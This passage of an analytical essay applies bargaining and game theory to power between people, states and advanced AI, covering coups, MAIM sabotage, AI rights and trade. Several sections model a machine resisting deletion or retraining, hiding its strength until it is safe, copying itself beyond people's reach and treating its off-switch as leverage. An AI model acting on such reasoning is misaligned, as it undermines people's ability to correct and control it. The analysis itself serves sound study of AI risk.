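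One objection is that developers could build AI to refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers often act out of self-interest. *The "dictator's endgame"*, by Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, finds that armies defend a dictator when their commanders' safety and income depend on his survival, and abandon him otherwise. A machine has no pension to lose and no relatives among the protesters, so any refusal would have to come from its training. Good training could make it refuse more reliably than a soldier would, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

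Deciding what counts as unlawful is difficult. If the president and the supreme court disagree about who won an election, the machine has to choose between them, and a plotter could prepare a legal argument for his side in advance. Generals may also refuse to buy weapons that can overrule them. An army of machines that decided for itself when to obey would have power over the public as well as the ruler, which is the danger described in the second species argument.

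A commenter on the *LessWrong* version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with machines would be safe from a mutiny by the soldiers, but the machines might turn out to have other aims, even if he had asked for perfect loyalty. He would then have nobody to send against them, so a cautious dictator might keep some human troops.

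### Countries without frontier AI

Only the United States and China have companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Anton Leicht argues that people in the other 193 countries have more to fear from AI than Americans do. American workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that taxes or restrains the AI companies, but workers in countries such as Portugal or Kenya can't.

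Leicht thinks the rest of the world could suffer the harms of AI without getting its benefits. Cheaper foreign competitors and better-equipped criminals will affect every country, whether or not it has good AI of its own, but access to the best AI depends on the American government. In April 2026, Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to organisations in the United States, and the American government objected when the company wanted to give others access. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. Later the government used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which in effect cut off access to another of its models worldwide.

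People in these countries might still live well, even if their countries experience relative disempowerment. Leicht expects such countries to keep getting richer, but more slowly than those at the frontier, and to end up with little influence over the countries that dominate AI.

A two-month delay would not cause this by itself. If AI made the leading economy grow by 30% a year, a country that was always two months behind would be only about 4% poorer. Patients who get a new drug two months late lose little in the long run. The delay matters much more in direct contests such as hacking or financial trading, where the result depends on whose AI is better. So the argument holds only if the gap grows or the economy consists largely of such contests.

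Leicht expects the gap to grow, because training costs keep rising and good models help to build better ones, but he says it's not yet clear how much a lead of a few months is worth. He also has doubts about the assumptions behind the argument, because economists haven't settled whether AI will replace most workers, and the benefits of past technologies eventually spread. For some years, the countries that held back might even feel vindicated as they watched the disruption in America.

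### What they could still trade on

Leicht advises countries to make deals now, while American companies are short of places to build data centres. A country could offer land, electricity and public tolerance in return for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. He thinks the United States would struggle to break such a deal, because it would lose computers that its companies had already paid for. But those computers would lose their value within a few years, so the guarantee would weaken unless the companies kept building there.

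| What a country has | Example | What would make it worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and building sites | Hosting American data centres | More construction in America, or AI that needs less computing |
| Minerals | Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt | Substitutes and new mines |
| Chip supply | Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, Taiwanese chips | Rival suppliers, perhaps helped by AI |
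| Factories and skilled staff | German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing, Indian biotechnology | Robots that can do the same work |
| Customers | The European Union's 450 million people | Falling incomes, or AI firms that trade mainly with one another |
| Territory and alliances | Military bases, support against a rival power | Weapons with longer range, or one power pulling far ahead |

Chip supply looks like the best of these. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Yet the Dutch government stopped it from selling those machines to China under American pressure. ASML relies on American parts, including a light source made in California, and the Netherlands relies on American protection. A country that supplies something essential can still be the weaker side if it needs the other country more.

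A small country with a useful harbour or large mineral deposits may gain as little from being needed as the serfs of eastern Europe did, if a stronger country can take what it wants. Skills are a safer source of bargaining power, since an invader can capture a chip factory but can't easily make its engineers and foreign suppliers keep it running.

Leicht warns that if a country built second-rate AI of its own and shut out American AI, its companies would fall behind foreign competitors and need protection too. It would also have little to offer other countries, because those with excellent AI wouldn't need to buy a worse version. This is a good argument against making independence the main plan, but Leicht underrates a modest alternative to American AI as a fallback. A government that could still run its hospitals on an older model would be much harder to threaten.

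### Threatening to break a rival's AI

Countries may also have leverage because others fear them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build AI that gave it control over everyone else. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could dictate terms to other countries, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other powers would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before either happened.

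Rival governments could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. A buried data centre would be harder to hit, but it would take three to five times as long to build and would not keep out hackers. Since every government can work this out, none should try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deterred the nuclear powers from attacking each other, and claims that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

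The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A country that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed, whereas a country whose AI project fails loses mainly the project. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. The government gains on average by going ahead if

(1 − s) × 100 > 10

So sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the state. Rivals can strengthen the deterrent by threatening other targets, as the paper suggests, but then they have to convince a nuclear-armed state that they would risk war over a computer program.

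Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The paper's own example, the computer worm Stuxnet, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Once an AI model has finished training, its owner can also copy it to other sites, so an attack has to come early.

That makes detection a serious problem. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a data centre can run a chatbot one week and train a dangerous model the next, and a software breakthrough might not be visible from outside. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections, agreed rules about which projects are unacceptable, and data centres far from cities. They also want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate. These measures would help, but they require a lot of cooperation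 between rivals who, according to the theory, are held back by threats.

MAIM is more believable as a way to cause delay and caution than as a guarantee. It also protects only countries that could carry out the threat, and most of Leicht's 193 countries could not.

### Being needed and being feared

A conscript who might refuse to shoot, a country that makes essential machines and a great power with good hackers all have leverage because a stronger party needs something from them or fears what they could do. A supplier loses leverage when the buyer finds a substitute, and AI could make that happen sooner in almost every case in the table. Leverage based on fear can last even after a party is no longer needed. Few countries need anything that North Korea produces, but its nuclear weapons have brought an American president to the negotiating table.

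Ordinary citizens can't copy North Korea. Crowds have frightened governments partly because the soldiers sent to stop them might change sides, which obedient machines would not do.

Competition between countries could speed up the replacement of soldiers by machines. Foreign threats once gave some rulers a reason to share power with their soldiers. If machines win wars, the same threats give rulers a reason to invest in machines instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a country which kept AI out of its armed forces would be outmatched. A government could therefore automate its army purely to defend its people from foreigners, and still remove one of their protections against the government.

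## Could people make lasting bargains with machines more capable than themselves?

People who expect to lose their leverage can try to trade it for something lasting while they still have it. Some conscripts got the vote in return for fighting, and Leicht wants countries without advanced AI to exchange building sites for guaranteed access to it. Humanity could try to make a similar deal with machines, cooperating with them now in return for a secure place later. But machines that had become stronger than people might break the deal, just as the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model stop paying the poor once the danger of revolt has passed.

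All this assumes that machines will have their own goals and pursue them long enough for a deal to matter to them. AI agents have exceeded their instructions, but that doesn't show that they have stable, long-term aims. If machines always did what their owners wanted, everyone else would have to bargain with the owners, who could break promises for much the same reasons.

### Why conflict is usually a mistake

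The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose people and a machine dispute a prize worth 1, perhaps a year's supply of electricity. The machine would win a conflict with probability 0.2, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The machine can then expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, and people 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Any deal that gives the machine between 0.1 and 0.3 of the prize, and people the rest, is better for both than fighting.

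Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that if war is costly, there are always deals that both sides should prefer to fighting, whatever the odds. Even a machine with a 90% chance of winning should accept a good enough offer. But if it could expect 0.8 of what is at stake from fighting, after the costs of war, people could keep at most 0.2.

Fearon gave two main reasons why countries fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, partly because each has a reason to bluff, or they may not trust each other to keep a deal.

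In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks both problems would be worse between people and machines. He considers AI with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. The outcome of a war would be hard to predict because nobody has fought such an opponent, AI tests are a poor guide to who would win, and biological weapons may not harm a computer. Many people may also assume that a machine could never resist them, and so see no reason to offer it anything.

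Suppose people think the machine's chance of winning is 0.2, but the machine puts it at 0.5. People will give up at most 0.3 of what is at stake, and the machine will accept no less than 0.4, so they can't agree. Two sides can be equally unsure and still make the same estimate, so uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal. Goldstein expects people and machines to make different estimates because they may analyse the same evidence differently. He therefore recommends better tests of AI abilities, and AI that reasons more like people do.

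### A promise nobody should believe

Even if both sides know the exact odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of two periods, and the machine's chance of winning a conflict is 0.2 now but 0.9 later. Whoever wins a conflict now takes both prizes, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period.

1. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in all.
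2. If they wait, the machine will later be able to expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting. It will accept no less than that, so people will keep at most 0.2.
3. Even if the machine lets people have the whole of the first prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to them.

| | People get | The machine gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Peace, on the best terms the machine would keep to | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
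| Peace, if people could count on half the later prize | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

So people would prefer to fight now, even though the conflict destroys 0.4 and both sides would do better under the deal in the last row. The machine would promise people half the later prize, but people know in advance that once it could take 0.8 by force, it would have no reason to settle for 0.5.

In this example, people prefer to fight whenever the machine's later chance of winning is above 0.7. If a limit on AI development held that chance at 0.6, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to people, more than they could get by fighting. Goldstein recommends such limits, especially on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

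Gradual change also makes peace easier to keep. With three periods instead of two, fighting at the start is worth 2.1 to people. If the machine's chance of winning jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 after the first period, peace is worth at most 1.4 to them. If it rises to 0.55 and then to 0.9, peace can be worth 2.1, as much as fighting. Goldstein worries that AI will improve in sudden jumps, as some abilities have before.

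Countries have attacked rivals out of fear that those rivals would become more powerful. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it did not want to face an Iraq with nuclear weapons later. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to become too strong.

Some disputes are hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, has a military advantage in any later war between the two countries. Goldstein thinks an off-switch for a machine would be a similar source of power. A machine that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who gave up their ability to switch the machine off.

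The example treats people as one party who can see what is coming. But a company that earns money from a machine has a strong reason to keep it running, while the risk falls on everyone. The machine would also have a reason to look weaker than it is until it is safe from attack. So people may well not fight in the first period, even if they would be better off doing so. They would then reach the second period without a deal and would have to accept whatever the machine offered. Unlike Israel in 1981, people can also choose not to build the stronger party at all.

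### Rights for machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. The aim is to keep people safe, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. It applies only to moderately powerful AI, because people can control much weaker systems and much stronger ones may need nothing from people.

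Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI with its own goals would expect this and have reason to resist, and people who expected resistance would have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation with these illustrative payoffs, where "attack" includes permanently switching the AI off and "ignore" means leaving the other side alone.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
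|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would have had if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

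A law against deleting AI might help a little. With that law in place, if people gave an obedient AI 1,500 of the 5,000 they could take from it, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would keep 3,500. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no such arrangement would work, because the AI would want more than 1,000, leaving people with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. These protections also cost people money, so an AI would expect people to repeal them.

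Contracts make both sides richer, so both have a reason to keep them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own projects. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but they could never enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because they would be destroyed too. If each side gains 3 from each exchange, it gains 5,001 from 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than it would gain from an attack.

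This calculation gives a distant exchange the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that counting later exchanges for less would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the two sides are patient enough. If each exchange counts 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so an attack is worth more however long the trade lasts. The series is worth at least 5,000 only if the reduction is no more than 0.06% per exchange. That limit is about 20% a year if the two sides trade every day, but only 0.7% if they trade once a month.

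A machine that expected its owner to replace it within months would be a poor trading partner, because it would not be there to enjoy most of the benefits, and its successor might not keep its promises. Giving an AI a secure future would make it more patient, but would also give it more time to become stronger.

Trade also requires trust. Each side does best by trading if the other trades, and by attacking if the other attacks. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, either should trade as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, that chance must be below 9%. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting machines rights would help here too, by showing them that people intended to cooperate.

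Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important customers of each other. These cases also differ from bargains with machines, because none of these groups was about to become able to do without the other.

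If one side keeps getting stronger, the payoffs for attacking can't stay the same for long. The two-period example shows how much trade would have to be worth to keep the peace. Suppose that peace later increases the total by G, because people do something that machines can't replace. The machine still insists on 0.8, but people could now keep 0.2 + G. Peace would then be worth at least as much to people as fighting if G were at least 0.2 and they got all of it. If machines could do everything without people, G would be zero and peace would again be worth less to people than fighting, with or without rights.

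Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would fail in that case. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since each could suddenly change the balance of power. These limits are sensible but hard to combine with property rights. An AI that could own money could pay somebody else to research how to improve it, and one that reinvested everything it earned could eventually own most of the world's capital. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems keep their rights only if the systems didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous, but somebody would have to enforce that condition as the systems grew more powerful.

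It is also hard to identify which AI made an agreement. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and also uses other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents had connected through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits authorising the connection. A penalty deters an AI only if it affects something the AI cares about. The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose are partly meant to solve this, because each would own computing power that its AI managers needed for their goals and would protect.

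### If a conflict starts

People have sometimes kept wars limited. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's home territory. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can agree on such limits without discussing them, because a coastline or a ban on poison gas is obvious to both.

Many limits work because each side has something similar to lose, as when one country spares another's cities to protect its own. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" in advance, which could match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. That might produce a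 clear border, but it would give machines somewhere to build power stations and factories out of people's reach, which would make them less dependent on trade.

### Why trade when you can take?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, thinks a sufficiently powerful machine would gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them. In *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), he accepts Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage but points out that it compares trade only with having no dealings, not with killing the other party and using its land.

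Suppose a machine earns 10 a year, after wages, from the work of the people living on some land. If it could earn 50 a year by using the land for robots and solar panels instead, it would gain by removing the people unless doing so cost more than 40 a year. Comparative advantage still makes trade with the people worthwhile, but it doesn't protect them if the machine would gain more by removing them.

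If machines are only moderately powerful, Yudkowsky's argument is weakest on what they would lose by removing people. Salib and Goldstein point out that people who were losing could destroy the things a machine wanted, as retreating armies burn crops. They mention a system that would do this automatically after a takeover. A machine could ignore such threats only if it could win quickly, with few losses and almost no risk. Yudkowsky is writing about a superintelligence that could do so, so he disagrees with Salib and Goldstein less than he appears to. Whether people could make lasting bargains depends on how long machines remain moderately powerful, which nobody knows.

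Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that machines would leave people alone because space has far more resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. He compares asking for that much with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't miss the money but won't send it to you, which shows that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. But rich people do give money to strangers, and a machine that cared about people even very slightly might leave them that much sunlight, though we can't use bargaining theory to predict whether it would care.

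### Ants and bees

People who doubt that machines would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that this is mainly because we can't tell ants what we want or agree on terms with them. Machines can already talk to us, so that obstacle wouldn't apply. Grace points out that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, mending cracks, keeping other insects off crops, or staying out of our kitchens. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day. We couldn't get this work by force, since all we can do is kill the ants and take their dirt.

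Grace is right that being much more powerful than someone doesn't make trade with them pointless. But even when two sides can communicate and make a deal, one side's work may not be worth buying. If tiny robots could clean pipes for $1 a day, we would use them instead of hiring ants, even if ants could talk.

A weaker party's usefulness may matter more than its ability to communicate. People cannot negotiate with bees, yet beekeepers house them and protect them from disease, and Californian almond growers rent more than a million hives every spring because pollinating the trees any other way would cost far more. The bees have no say in where the hives go. People who remained useful to machines that had all the power could likewise be looked after but have no say in how they were treated.

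### Would machines keep our laws?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live well for a long time among much more capable robots if the robots kept peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. He doesn't think people should rely on machines needing them forever. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living in such a future to retiring to a foreign country. Retired people have little work to offer, and they need their neighbours to respect property but not to share their values. Under a shared law, robots would have a reason to leave people's property alone, because violating people's property rights could weaken the rules that protected their own.

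Bargains with more capable machines could last if those machines were very unequal in power, because a weaker machine might defend people's property for fear of losing its own next. Such bargains would be much less secure if the machines could agree to take what people owned and then stop. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments to one another that people can't make. If so, they might be able to rob people together without any of them fearing that it would be next.

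American settlers relied on property law in their dealings with one another, but in 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Native American tribes could sell their land only to the government. Taking tribal land did not make settlers' own farms insecure, because everyone knew which rules applied to whom. It would be just as easy to apply separate rules to people and machines. Retired people have better protection than humans would have from machines, because the young own property under the same rules and expect to grow old, whereas machines would not become human.

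Stronger parties have kept some promises to weaker ones and broken others.

| Promise | What happened | What helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, 1868: the Sioux keep the Black Hills | It took them in 1877 | Prospectors had found gold, and the army could force the Sioux to submit |
| China, 1984: Hong Kong keeps its own system for 50 years from 1997 | China imposed a sweeping security law in 2020 | Hong Kong's economy had shrunk from about 18% of the size of China's to about 2% |
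| Russia, 1994: it will respect Ukraine's borders | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 | Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and nobody had promised to fight for it |
| The United States, 1977: Panama gets the canal | It handed the canal over in 1999 | American ships could go on using it, and keeping it by force would have been costly |
| The United States, 1850s: tribes in what is now Washington State keep their fishing rights | The state restricted them for a century, but since 1974 courts have let the tribes take up to half the catch | Federal judges could overrule the state |

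No single cause explains any of these cases. Ukraine, for instance, had the weapons but not the codes to launch them. Still, the broken promises mostly resemble the two-period example. The weaker side had lost much of what made the promise worth keeping, or the stronger side had found something it wanted more. The United States kept its promise to Panama partly because it would have gained little by breaking it.

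The fishing rights are the most hopeful case for Hanson's argument. The tribes had little power, but they won because the state of Washington couldn't ignore a federal court, and the federal government had its own reasons for wanting states to obey its courts. The law can therefore protect a weak party if someone stronger than that party's opponent enforces it. But the tribes took about 120 years to win. In 1980, the Supreme Court decided that the government owed the Sioux more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

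If one machine became stronger than every government, nobody could enforce the law against it. Several machines that kept one another in check could enforce the law, if enough of them preferred the existing rules. Hanson's proposal therefore depends on power staying divided, and on people being part of the legal system before machines can set up their own.

### What people could still offer

People have a good deal to offer machines at present, but most of it would lose its value at some point.

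| What people could offer | What would end its value |
|---|---|
| Computers, power stations and land | Once people have sold them, they have nothing more to sell |
| Repairing equipment and running chip factories | Robots that can do this work |
| Other work that would take up scarce computing | A shortage of something people also need, such as energy |
| Legal ownership and protection by the courts | Machines that can defend their own property |
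| A promise not to switch the machine off | Copies that people can't find or reach |
| A promise not to destroy things in a conflict | A way to win before people can react |

Salib and Goldstein's case for long-lasting trade relies mostly on the third row. Like Noah Smith, they think scarce computing could keep people's work valuable. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which hires people to maintain its computers so that its chips can keep searching. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a reason to hire people. But people need energy too, so if the AI were short of energy rather than computing, it would do better to take over the power stations and let people starve.

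Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. It could just as well build chip factories and be short of energy again. People would be safe only while the AI was short of something they did not make scarcer.

How long the other items keep their value depends more on robots and construction than on intelligence, since machines would need people until robots could mine, manufacture and repair everything in the supply chain, including the robots themselves. That could take decades, or much less if machines greatly sped up the work. The promise not to switch a machine off could lose its value sooner, because a machine could copy itself to a hidden computer without the help of robots.

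People could make these advantages last longer by choosing carefully what to sell. In the two-period example, if the machine could hand over an extra 0.2 at the start, peace would be as good for people as fighting, because they wouldn't have to trust the machine to deliver it later. Medical knowledge would suit this kind of upfront transfer, since a machine can't take back a cure that people know how to make. People could also rent out computers instead of selling them, and sell chips but never the factories that make them. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the machines would have to keep buying them, at least until they had their own factories.
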